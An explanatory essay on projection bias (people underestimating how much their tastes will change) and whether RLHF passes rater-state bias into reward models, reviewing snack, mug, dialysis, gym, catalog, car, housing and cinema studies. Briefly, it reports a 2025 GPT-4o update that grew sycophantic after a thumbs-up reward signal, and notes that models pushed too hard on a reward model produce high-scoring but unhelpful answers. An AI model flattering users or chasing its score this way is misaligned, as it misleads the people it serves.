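# Projection bias in human feedback about future states, and what reward models learn from it

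## How human judgments train a model, and what projection bias is

Projection bias is a systematic error in how people predict their own future tastes. People usually see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much, so their predictions are too close to what they want now. Economists and psychologists have studied the error mainly in patients, shoppers and savers. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and some answers only turn out well or badly months later. Whether training passes the error on to the assistant's behaviour is an empirical question.

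Suppose that on a freezing day in January a woman asks an AI assistant for help with her August holiday. The assistant writes two plans and asks which she prefers. One is a fortnight on a beach in southern Spain, where the afternoons will reach 37°C. The other is a fortnight of walking and swimming among Norwegian lakes, at about 20°C. She picks the beach, but in August, lying in the heat, she would rather be in Norway. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) introduces projection bias with a similar example, in which people who plan their summer holidays in winter may choose places that are too warm. Here, the woman's choice also becomes training data, which makes her a rater, meaning anyone, paid or not, whose judgment helps to train a model.

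### From one choice to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses her choice to train the assistant. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

First, developers collect feedback. The model produces two or more outputs for the same request, a rater compares them, and the system stores a preference label, which records which output the rater preferred. Some interfaces ask for more detail. Raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, for example, used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces such answers to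 "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The record is then the same for a rater who leans slightly towards the beach and one who dreads Norway.

Second, developers train a reward model on the labels. This is usually a language model too, adapted so that it reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in score into a probability of being preferred:

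P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two plans, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for plan A gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A single January label raises the beach plan's score a little and lowers the lake plan's. From many thousands of labels, the reward model learns which features of an answer are associated with being chosen, and it can then score answers that no one has rated.

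The formula uses only the difference between the two plans' scores. If cold weather made every holiday look better by the same amount, the labels would not change and the reward model would learn nothing from it. The rater's condition biases the labels when it makes one plan look better relative to the other, as cold weather does for a beach holiday.

Third comes policy optimisation, where "policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model that writes the answers. The model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the writing model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective, which in words is to maximise

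(average score) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model trained too hard to raise its score starts to produce answers that score well but don't help anyone. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't identify which parts of the score are wrong. If the reward model overvalues hot beaches, the assistant will still drift towards recommending them, and a larger β will only reduce the drift.

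Two features of this set-up matter when the value of an answer is realised later. First, standard RLHF treats a request and its answer as a complete episode, so the score is given when the text is finished and later events don't change it. Second, the formal framework that Casper and colleagues set out assumes that a rater has desires that fit some reward function, and that the feedback depends on the rater, the outputs and random noise. They add that reality departs from this framework in several ways. The framework also leaves out the weather where the rater is. Cold weather is hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but is missing from the reward model's data. It doesn't behave like random noise either, since it pushes every chilly rater the same way. Lambert makes a related point about the underlying theory in a lecture. The usual justification for reducing preferences to one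 number is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which requires preferences to obey certain axioms. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF satisfy essentially none of them, and gives as one reason that they drift during and after labelling.

### Where people's judgments still enter training

Developers have largely stopped using human judgments for some kinds of task, so all this matters less there. Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after its initial training on huge quantities of text. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and developers use the result as the reward, but no such check exists for a holiday plan.

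Recent documents from developers show that they still use people's preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through data platforms. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model learns, among other things, to follow "human preference and safety signals". For style, Microsoft combines a reward model with language models prompted to act as judges, and applies them to conversations from outside vendors, the logs of its Copilot assistant, and Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models. One category of request is practical guidance, which presumably includes holiday plans.

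Developers can also train models on ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and the company thought the new signal had probably contributed. There is less public evidence about the use of ratings in newer models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company trained the model on data from users of its products, subject to opt-outs, but does not list ratings separately.

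So a preference given in January can still affect a trained model, though human preferences play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022, when post-training was mostly RLHF.

### The definition

Loewenstein and colleagues begin with a utility function u(c, s), which measures how much a person enjoys consumption c in state s. Consumption includes any experience that affects her well-being at the time, from eating a snack to living with an illness. Her state is whatever currently shapes her tastes, such as hunger, mood, habit or the weather. She may therefore value the same beach differently when she is hot than when she is cold.

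Now let her be in state s′ and try to predict how much she will enjoy c later, in state s. The correct answer is u(c, s). Under what the 2003 paper calls simple projection bias, her prediction, which they write with a tilde, is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

The vertical bar reads "given that she is now in state". The prediction is a weighted average of what she will really feel and what she would feel if she had the experience in her present state. The weight on the second feeling, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. She predicts correctly at α = 0 and assumes her future tastes will be her present ones at α = 1.

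Put invented numbers on the holiday, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the heat of August the beach is worth 4 to her and the lakes 7. To the person shivering in January, the beach is worth 9 and the lakes 3. With α = 0.5:

beach: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5  lakes: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5

She picks the beach by a margin of 1.5, though the lakes would have been better by 3. She correctly expects the beach to appeal less in August than it does now (6.5 against 9) and the lakes to appeal more (5 against 3), but she predicts only half of each change. With these numbers, the bias changes her choice only when α exceeds one third. Below that, she still underrates the lakes but chooses them, so the label is correct.

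Projection bias, by definition, involves correctly predicting the direction in which one's tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues know of one possible exception to this pattern. People seem to expect to get used to noise, but they tend to grow more irritated by it. If the Norwegian hotel were beside a main road and our rater expected to get used to the traffic noise, she would be making a mistake about her future tastes, but it would not be projection bias.

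"Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility" also acknowledges that its formula is simpler than the psychology. The formula uses one α for every kind of state, so it assumes a person is as bad at foreseeing thirst as at foreseeing addiction. It also rules out asymmetric cases, such as someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. α is therefore safer to read as a number for a particular kind of change in a particular setting than as a trait that a rater carries from task to task.

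In a working-paper version with the same title, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) suggest anchoring as one plausible cause of the error, with people starting from their present tastes and adjusting too little. The evidence that the error exists is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. In one experiment, office workers choosing a snack for the following week leaned towards what suited their hunger at the time of choosing.

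### Errors that produce the same label

The stored record contains only the rater's preference for plan A. Projection bias could explain that preference, but at least three other errors would produce the same record.

Present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever is near, is often confused with projection bias because both favour the present in some sense. But present bias alone wouldn't change how someone ranks the two holidays, because both happen in August and she would discount them by the same factor. It can change her choice only if part of a plan happens now. Suppose the lake plan requires spending this evening booking mountain huts, while the beach takes one click. A rater who picks the beach to avoid the chore may correctly predict that she would enjoy the lake more. Loewenstein and colleagues make a similar distinction. With present bias, which they call hyperbolic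 discounting, a person's real preferences conflict over time, and she can be fully aware of it. With projection bias, the conflict comes from a misprediction. She cannot be aware of the misprediction while she is making it, although she may know that she is prone to such errors, like the shopper who has learned not to go to the supermarket hungry.

A false belief about facts is easier to correct than projection bias. If a rater thinks that August afternoons in southern Spain are 27 degrees, a climate table will change her mind. But if she has projection bias, she can read "37 degrees" in the table while sitting in a cold room and still think it sounds lovely. The two errors can be hard to tell apart. The 2003 model assumes that people correctly foresee their future state but mispredict what they will want in it. The paper concedes that it would make little difference to assume instead that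 people underestimate how much their state will change. A rater who accepts the forecast but imagines being only pleasantly warm fits either description.

Mood can also bias a rater's judgment without involving any prediction. Suppose January has made her gloomy, and she thinks the beach plan is better written because it opens in a cheerful tone. Her mood has affected her judgment of the text in front of her, as it would if she were comparing two summaries of a news story, where there is no later experience to predict. But mood also counts as a state in the definition above, so if the same gloom made her overestimate how much she will need cheering up in August, that would be projection bias. Rater-state bias is a useful name for the broader category, which covers any systematic shift in labels caused by the rater's condition while labelling. Evidence that tired or unhappy raters label differently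 is evidence of rater-state bias, but more is needed to show that the difference came from a mistaken prediction about the future.

She may also have made no error. Seven months of looking forward to a beach may be worth something to her, and if so, her choice in January was better than it looks once she is there in August.

### Predicting for oneself and for a stranger

So far the rater has been planning her own holiday. ChatGPT users are in the same position when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers, and the 2003 definition describes this case. The rater has lived through her own summers and may remember them.

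A paid rater who sees the same two plans must instead estimate how much a stranger with different tastes will enjoy the holiday, in a state that neither of them is in yet. The formula doesn't guarantee that people make the same error when they predict for others, but there are signs of a similar one. People who had just received a coffee mug overestimated what others would pay for one, which Loewenstein and colleagues call interpersonal projection bias. Paid raters also work from written instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether they follow those instructions or their own values, and whether labels from a workplace carry over to end users. An instruction to check the August temperatures might make part of the judgment a matter of fact rather than taste.

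Users and paid raters also differ in their circumstances. Users who plan summer holidays in winter tend to be cold, so their errors should lean the same way. Paid raters may not be in the same state as users. Casper and colleagues report that roughly half of the raters in OpenAI's 2022 work were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Any who were labelling from Manila in January would have had little reason to long for a hot beach, though they may well have been tired, hungry or bored, which could also have biased their judgments.

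## Experiments on people predicting their own tastes

Hunger is a good test of whether people can predict their own tastes because it rises and falls within hours, and every adult has had thousands of chances to learn how it affects them. If office workers still mispredict what they will want to eat, inexperience can't be the reason.

### A snack for next week

For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) visited banks, insurance companies, shops, a hospital and a university in Amsterdam and offered employees free snacks. Each employee chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and borrelnoten (coated peanuts). The researchers didn't use the words "healthy" or "unhealthy" with the employees, or tell them they were in an experiment.

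Some employees chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers also told each person whether the snack would come after lunch or at about 4:30 or 5. This made four groups of 50, and the percentages choosing an unhealthy snack were:

| | Hungry when the snack arrives | Sated when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
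| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The employees took their future hunger into account, since far more of them chose junk food for a hungry afternoon than for the hour after lunch. But if they had predicted correctly, the two rows would match, because what someone will want at five o'clock next Thursday doesn't depend on when they are asked. Instead, being hungry at the time of choosing raised the unhealthy share by 16 points in one column and 22 in the other.

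Loewenstein and colleagues read the table as a direct picture of projection bias. They treat the groups whose hunger was the same both times (78% and 26%) as showing true preferences. The formula for α, the strength of the bias, then gives two estimates:

hungry now, sated later: 42 = (1 − α) × 26 + α × 78, so α = 16/52 ≈ 0.31

sated now, hungry later: 56 = (1 − α) × 78 + α × 26, so α = 22/52 ≈ 0.42

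Both estimates are rough. The formula describes how much a person enjoys something, while the table counts how many people chose each option. Someone who loves Snickers will pick one whether hungry or not, and only people who were nearly undecided switch. The number of switches therefore depends on how many people were nearly undecided, as well as on α. With only 50 people in each group, the 16-point gap also has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the data can't show that hungry people predict better than sated ones. The evidence that current hunger matters at all is much stronger, because it draws on all 200 employees (p < 0.004).

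A bigger problem with treating 78% and 26% as true preferences is that people took far more junk food than they had planned when Read and van Leeuwen came back a week later and offered everyone a free choice again. Based on the figures for who changed their minds, about 92% and 88% of the two groups that were now hungry took junk food, compared with 82% and 70% of the two that were now sated. The group that was hungry both times went from 78% to 92%. Projection bias can't explain that rise, because these people were already in the state they were predicting for.

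Read and van Leeuwen put the rise down to self-control. They compare these employees to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, knowing how much they will want the next one. So the first choices mix a forecast of what the person will want with a view about what she ought to eat. If the second choices are the true preferences, the formula can't fit the data, because hungry people choosing for a sated moment picked junk food 42% of the time, and no weighted average of 82% and 92% comes to 42%. The α of 0.31 or 0.42 is therefore meaningful only as a comparison of one plan with another. That comparison is defensible, since good intentions lower the figures in both rows and don't explain why the rows differ, but it means the experiment never compares a prediction with what the person later enjoyed.

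Uncertainty doesn't explain the difference between the rows either. An employee who isn't sure how hungry she will be next Thursday might sensibly hedge, but she has the same reason to hedge whether she chooses after lunch or at five. Uncertainty would therefore shrink the difference between the columns and leave the rows equal.

Impatience is harder to rule out. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (Skrynka and Vincent, 2019) found that hunger makes people less willing to wait, and not only for food. Both snacks arrive at the same time, so a wish to eat sooner favours neither. But a Mars bar is pleasant at once and bad for you later, so a hungry person who temporarily cares less about the distant future might choose it for next week without mispredicting how much they will like it. Tiredness could also have influenced the choices, since the late-afternoon groups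 were presumably more tired as well as hungrier. Under any of these explanations, a choice for next week depends on the chooser's condition today, but it is less certain than it appears from the table that the cause is a misprediction of taste.

### Ownership, craving and tedious work

People usually ask more to give up a coffee mug they own than they would pay to get one, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people predict this effect in themselves. They showed participants a mug, asked them to imagine owning it, and had them write down the lowest price at which they would sell it. Later the participants received the mug and filled in the same form, and their actual selling prices were significantly higher than they had predicted.

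One could object that the first form was about imaginary money and the second about real money. A later experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) avoids this by paying participants for accurate predictions, though the predictions were about other people. On average, owners wanted $6.37 and non-owners would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39. With these averages, the formula gives an α of 0.46 for owners and 0.44 for non-owners. Both are close to the snack estimates, but I wouldn't read much into that, because one set comes from prices and the other from a count of snacks.

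Curiosity seems to work similarly. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which participants could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose afterwards, when they had become curious. This is weaker evidence than the mug results, because the people who chose first hadn't seen the questions and may not have known how interesting they were.

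Drug craving is the most extreme state in this literature. *State-dependent preferences, projection and attribution bias* (Schilbach, 2020), a set of MIT lecture slides, describes an experiment by Badger and colleagues (2007) on 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction. All of them took regular doses of buprenorphine, a substitute that prevents withdrawal symptoms, and knew what an extra dose was like. The researchers measured how much money an extra dose was worth to them, either two hours before a scheduled dose or just after one. The median value of an extra dose later the same day was $75 when measured before the scheduled dose and $50 when measured after it. For an extra dose the following week, the medians were $60 and $35.

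Craving therefore added $25 to the value of a dose today and the same $25 to a dose next week, when today's craving would have passed. Under the formula, the second gap should be α times the first, which makes α equal to 1, or complete projection. That estimate is unreliable because it comes from the medians of 13 people, and Schilbach's slide carries a "small-sample alarm". There is also some doubt about the first gap, since The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes the $75 as the price of an immediate dose, not one later in the day. The direction of the result is still informative because these patients regularly went through the cycle of craving and relief, yet their current craving still affected how they valued next week's dose.

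The evidence on tiredness and boredom is less dramatic, but it comes from more people and is closer to the situation of a paid rater several hours into a shift. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) had 100 participants decide over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages, some immediately and some on later dates. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which is present bias. Separately, they chose 4–12% fewer tasks when deciding just after a bout of work than when deciding just before one.

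The design measures both errors in the same people, so one can't be mistaken for the other. Another possible explanation for the lower figure is that people who have just finished working remember better how dull the tasks are, which would make that figure the more accurate one. This is plausible in the first week but less so by the seventh, when everyone has done plenty of transcription.

An error of this kind can change people's plans without changing what they finally do. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, shows this with a model of a student, Anna, whose degree of projection bias, α, is 0.5. Each hour of revision is worth 3 units to her, and the unpleasantness of revising starts at 0 and grows by one unit an hour, so she should stop after 3 hours. Before she begins, she feels fresh, expects only half the unpleasantness she will experience, and plans to work for 6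 hours. Two hours in, she feels worse and plans 4 hours in total. After 3 hours, the unpleasantness she feels equals the value of the work, so she stops at the right time.

Anna's forecasts were wrong all day, but this did her no harm because she could keep revising them. If she had promised a friend at breakfast that she would put 6 hours into a joint project, she could not have revised that number. A preference label is more like the promise, because the rater gives it once, in whatever state she is in, and training uses it unchanged.

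*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2019), a registration for an online experiment with no results reported, proposes measuring the bias directly by asking people, both when rested and when tired, how much future work they would accept. In the design, listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), a public register of economics trials, about 150 people work in three sessions and are randomly assigned to do the heavy session first or second. Everyone does the same total amount of work, so by the end of the second session some people are more tired than others but nobody knows more about the task. If funding allowed, Kaufmann would test the same people again months later to see whether each person's α stays the same. In a related online experiment for a master's thesis supervised by Kaufmann, Batmanov found that people with more symptoms of depression showed less projection bias, by the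 equivalent of 0.5 to 1 task. This is only one thesis, but it gives some reason to doubt that a single α would fit every rater.

### Illness, and tastes that change slowly

The medical studies are about slower changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, who asked people to rate life on long-term kidney dialysis on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who weren't patients predicted 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

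Projection bias can explain why the healthy people overestimated how much dialysis would change their lives. The relevant "state" is how accustomed a person is to dialysis, and a healthy person isn't accustomed to it at all. She knows that patients get used to things, but underestimates how much her own tastes would change, so she overestimates the lasting harm to her happiness.

To calculate α from these two numbers, we would also need the rating that someone would give life on dialysis before adapting to it at all. If we guess that this rating is 0.2, α is 0.47, and if we guess 0.3, α is 0.65.

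The dialysis result also has rival explanations that the snack and mug experiments avoid. Patients may use the scale differently, so that 0.56 from someone who has been ill for years means something different from 0.56 from a healthy person. Baron and colleagues tested this by making the scales more precise, and the gap between patients and non-patients grew. Healthy people may also be subject to a focusing illusion, in which they think only about the dialysis machine and forget that patients also have friends, meals and television. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003) tried several ways to widen people's focus, but the healthy participants' estimates fell, moving further from what patients report. Prompting them to think about adaptation brought their estimates closer, which is decent evidence that missed adaptation accounts for part of the gap, though it doesn't show how much.

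Patients may also differ from non-patients in ways that no rating scale can correct. Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel (2001) avoided this problem by following the same people over time. They asked patients waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without a new kidney. Those who got one had predicted a better life than they later reported, and those who didn't had predicted a worse one. Underestimating how much they would adapt explains both errors, while general optimism or general pessimism would each explain only one.

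A simple tendency to exaggerate the effect of any big event would do the same. A study of academics by Gilbert and colleagues (1998) offers slight evidence against that explanation. Schilbach reports that professors predicted fairly accurately how getting or missing tenure would feel at first, but were wrong about the long term. Someone who exaggerates everything should be wrong about the first weeks too. However, the study's data on the first weeks came from former assistant professors looking back, who may have misremembered how they felt.

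Researchers don't agree on how to classify results like these. In *Time's Influence*, a systematic review of biases in decisions about the future, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) treat projection bias as separate from "impact bias", the tendency to overestimate how strongly or for how long an event will affect one's feelings. The medical evidence would fit either category. It is probably more relevant than the snack experiments to a rater comparing two pieces of advice about, say, a career change or an operation, but it is less clearly evidence of projection bias.

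### A gym habit that may never have formed

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, tested whether people fail to foresee that they will form a good habit. They recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who didn't go to the gym regularly, and had usable data on 111. Everyone could earn $25 for a single visit in the first week. Over the next four weeks, the 54 people in the treatment group could earn $100 by going twice a week, and 43 of them did. The other 57 got no such offer. Participants predicted their attendance for five later weeks, once before the paid month and once after it.

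Acland and Levy reported that in roughly the two months after the payments stopped, the treatment group made 0.188 more visits a week than the others, which about doubled their attendance. They took this to be a new habit. Both groups predicted fewer visits in the second round than in the first, but the treatment group's predictions fell by 0.421 visits a week less. Acland and Levy interpreted this as people failing to imagine the habit before they had it, then correcting their predictions once they did. If they are right, this is projection bias about a slow change in taste. Unlike the snack experiment, the study recorded both predictions and behaviour from the same people.

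The estimated habit effect was barely significant even as first published, at 0.188 with a standard error of 0.095. März (2019), in a *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, showed that Acland and Levy had reported the statistics wrongly and that the correct estimates don't confirm any habit. If there was no habit, participants were right not to predict one, and the experiment gives no evidence of projection bias. Participants also overestimated how often they would go to the gym, by a factor of 2 to 5.5, but Acland and Levy attribute that to people not foreseeing their own present bias.

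Kaufmann's 2021 paper still lists the gym experiment among the evidence for projection bias, without mentioning the comment that corrected it. I wouldn't include the experiment in that list.

The other studies in this section have not been challenged as directly, but that doesn't show they would hold up. Most of the later support comes from experiments that test the same idea in a new way. For hunger, Gülüm Taş and colleagues cite Fisher and Rangel (2014), who found that people mispredict their desires when their current state differs from the one they will be in when they consume. They also cite Briz and colleagues (2015), whose participants would pay different amounts for the same things depending on how hungry they were. The second finding is less relevant than it sounds, because a hungry person who pays more for a sandwich she is about to eat has not mispredicted anything.

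The review found 18 studies of projection bias that met its criteria, many of them about real purchases rather than laboratory predictions. It covered only peer-reviewed journals, not theses or conference papers, so it would have missed unpublished experiments that found no bias. The published record therefore probably makes the effect look somewhat larger and more consistent than it is. I suspect the basic effect for hunger would remain if unpublished results were included, because current hunger mattered in both halves of the table and related experiments found similar results, but I'm not confident that the 0.31 figure would stay the same.

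### When people get the direction wrong

When people predict how much traffic noise will annoy them, they get even the direction of the change wrong, which the projection bias formula can't describe. Suppose the noise from a new road annoys a resident at 5 on an invented scale today and will annoy her at 7 in a year, but she expects to get used to it and predicts 3. The formula gives 3 only if α is 2, which the model doesn't allow.

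Loewenstein and colleagues say that, apart from noise, virtually all the evidence on mispredicted tastes fits projection bias, the error of predicting too little change. I think this overstates the fit. Read and van Leeuwen mention experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music. They also mention that Read and Loewenstein (1995) found people choosing more variety in their future snacks than they turned out to want. These people were right about the direction of the change, since people do tire of a song, but they overestimated its size.

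So the sign of the error depends on the kind of change. People seem to underestimate how much hunger, craving, tiredness and ownership will change their tastes, and to overestimate how much repetition will. A formula that corrects for projection bias can therefore make some forecasts worse. For example, someone might rate her enjoyment of a song 7 out of 10 today, predict a 3 after a month of daily listening, and then rate it 5. A correction that assumes an α of 0.5 would treat her prediction as too close to her current rating and lower it from 3 to −1, further from the actual 5.

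## Evidence from purchases and returns

The experiments on snacks, mugs and dull tasks involved small stakes, and people might predict their tastes more carefully when they are spending thousands of dollars. Researchers can test this with sales records, where buyers spend their own money and many have owned the same kind of product before. Nobody chooses the weather, so once researchers adjust for the season, an unusually cold day is much like randomly assigning some shoppers to the cold.

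### Coats that go back

Cold weather may increase coat sales simply by reminding people that they need a new coat. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, therefore used records of about two million orders of cold-weather clothing to test whether the temperature on the day of the order was related to the probability of a return. When the order day was 30°F (17°C) colder, that probability rose by 0.57 percentage points, a relative increase of 3.95%. This implies that about 144 of every 1,000 items would normally be returned, and about 150 if the order day had been 30°F colder.

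Customers return coats for many reasons, such as a poor fit or a lost job. But needs that change after the order should not depend on the temperature on the day it was placed, so they can't explain the six extra returns. Cold days tend to come in runs, so someone who orders in the cold will often open the parcel in the cold too, when a coat looks useful. If she predicted her tastes correctly, she should be no more likely to return it than someone who ordered on a warmer day, and perhaps less likely. A customer with projection bias overestimates how much she will want the coat, and sometimes finds this out when it arrives. The returns probably understate how often this happens, since many people will keep a coat they slightly regret rather than make a trip to the post office.

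A stronger objection is that cold weather may bring in half-hearted buyers who would not otherwise have ordered. They would return more coats even if they predicted their own tastes correctly, so a higher return rate is consistent with both this explanation and projection bias.

Conlin and colleagues also estimated α at about 0.5 using a structural model, a set of equations for how customers make decisions in which α is one of the unknowns. This is close to the laboratory estimates, and correcting biased labels afterwards would require an estimate of this kind. But the estimate depends on the model's other assumptions. A customer who understands her own tastes but takes one freezing day as a sign of a hard winter would also order too many coats and send some back.

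### Convertibles, snowstorms and swimming pools

Cars and houses raise the stakes much further. Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, studied more than forty million sales of new and used vehicles, from about a fifth of new-car dealerships in the United States between 2001 and 2008. They compared each week's sales in a local market with what that market usually sold at that time of year. This removes the sensible seasonal pattern, in which convertible sales peak in April because the buyer has the whole summer ahead. The remaining effects come from weather that was unusual for the week:

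| Type of vehicle | Usual share of sales | Unusual weather | Change in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 2.6% | 20°F (11°C) warmer | +0.22 |
| Convertible | 2.6% | Clear sky instead of overcast | +0.17 |
| Four-wheel drive | 33.5% | 20°F colder | +1.0 |
| Four-wheel drive | 33.5% | About 10 inches (25 cm) of snow | +1.0 |
| Black | 12.6% | 20°F warmer | −0.26 |
| Black | 12.6% | Clear sky instead of overcast | −0.71 |

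The effect in the first row is equivalent to 8.5% more convertibles sold. In Chicago, an unusually warm week raised their share of sales even in November, with winter still to come. In Miami, unusual warmth made no detectable difference. Nationally, the temperature effect disappeared in places and weeks where the normal daily high was already above about 80°F (27°C). That fits projection bias, because extra heat doesn't make an open car nicer to drive on a day that is already hot.

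The snow figures are harder to interpret. Sales of four-wheel-drive vehicles fell during and after snowstorms, and their share rose only because sales of others fell further. Some of the effect therefore reflects who is willing to go to a dealership in the snow.

Buyers can enjoy a convertible during the warm week in which they buy it, so some response to the weather is reasonable. Busse and colleagues used earlier estimates of how strongly car buyers respond to price to express the weather's effect in dollars. They calculated that 20 degrees of warmth moved sales as much as a price change of between $567 and $1,133 on a $40,000 convertible would. Few people would pay that much for one sunny week, especially when they could rent a convertible instead.

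House sales separate the decision from the enjoyment more cleanly, because buyers sign a contract about two months before they complete the purchase. The researchers used over four million sales and compared prices for the same house at different times. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of the research, houses with swimming pools sold for 0.22 percentage points more than expected when the contract was signed between June and August, and 0.18 points less when it was signed between December and February. On an average price of $398,000, the difference is about $1,600. Someone who signs in August will typically move in around October, when the next swimming season is furthest away, so a buyer looking forward to an early swim should pay less in August. She may, however, underestimate how long the purchase will take, and so misjudge when she can use the pool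 rather than how much she will value it.

Central air conditioning also added more to the price in summer, though the seasonal difference was smaller than for pools. The value of a fireplace didn't vary with the season. A simple projection-bias account predicts that fireplaces add more to the price in winter, so this result counts somewhat against it.

The weather may also influence major life decisions. In *Weather to Go to College*, Simonsohn (2010) used a survey to show that cloudy weather makes academic activities more appealing, and found evidence consistent with projection bias in the enrolment decisions of 1,284 prospective students.

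### Tickets for a single evening

A convertible lasts for years, so it is hard to say how much the weather on the day of purchase should matter to the buyer. This is easier to judge for a ticket to an outdoor film on a particular night. Buchheim and Kolaska (2016), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, studied online orders for such tickets at a Munich cinema from 2004 to 2011. The cinema showed the film even in the rain and gave no refunds, and its website warned customers of this before they paid.

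Advance orders for cinema tickets were 40–50% higher on a completely sunny day than on a completely cloudy one, after allowing for the weather expected on the night of the film. The effect was about as large for tickets bought more than three weeks ahead. Orders also changed with the weather from hour to hour. The percentages are large partly because there were few orders. The cinema received about seven online orders per film on the day before the showing and about one per film four days before, with an average of two or three tickets per order.

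In Munich, one day's sunshine slightly predicted the next day's but nothing further ahead, while the published forecast was informative. So customers had no good reason to treat a sunny day as a sign of good weather later in the week.

The cinema also knew which customers never collected their tickets, and an unused ticket is roughly equivalent to a returned coat. Across all advance orders from 2009 to 2011, the predicted share of unused tickets was 10% for those bought under cloud and 13% for those bought in full sun, a difference that could easily be chance. On nights when it rained, the shares were 21% and 29%, but the difference was only weakly significant. The evidence was stronger for evenings that turned out less sunny than the forecast implied, when the shares were 17% and 26%. It makes sense that the difference would appear mainly on disappointing evenings, because people who were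 too optimistic about sitting outdoors won't find out if the weather is good.

### Timing, test drives and attention

Good weather might only bring forward purchases that people would have made anyway. If so, sales should fall below normal in the following days or weeks. Busse and colleagues found no later dip that could account for the rise in convertible sales, and purchases brought forward could explain only a small part of the rise for four-wheel drives. Cinema orders were, if anything, slightly higher after recent sunshine. Roth Tran (2022) found that weather had lasting effects on a clothing and sporting-goods brand's sales, even after allowing for shifts between days, between stores and to the website. This makes shifts in timing a weaker explanation in general, but without data on regret, the study can't show that anyone bought the wrong thing.

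The weather's effect on convertible sales does not seem to come only from what buyers learn by test-driving with the roof down on a warm day. Cloud cover had a large effect on sales even though it doesn't prevent a test drive. The weather also affected people who had owned a convertible before and so had less to learn. The cinema study is stronger on this point because its customers ordered online, with nothing to test. Repeat customers, including those who had bought tickets for an earlier film on a night when it rained, reacted to sunshine about as much as everyone else.

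The most serious alternative explanation to projection bias is that weather changes what people pay attention to. Economists call how much something stands out its "salience". Sunshine might remind people that the outdoor cinema exists, or it might make someone already considering a ticket think mostly about one feature of the evening, such as sitting under a clear sky.

Sales figures alone can't rule out the possibility that buyers were simply reminded of something they needed, so the evidence has to come from what people do later. Someone who remembers that she needs a coat, and values it correctly, should be happy to keep it. Reminders remain a possible explanation only if the people who need them are also more likely to change their minds, which is the problem of half-hearted buyers again. Buchheim and Kolaska calculated that, for this to be true at the cinema, the extra customers who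 bought because of the sun would have to waste 19% of their tickets overall and up to 44% on rainy nights. Those rates are high for people who had read the warning, but not impossible.

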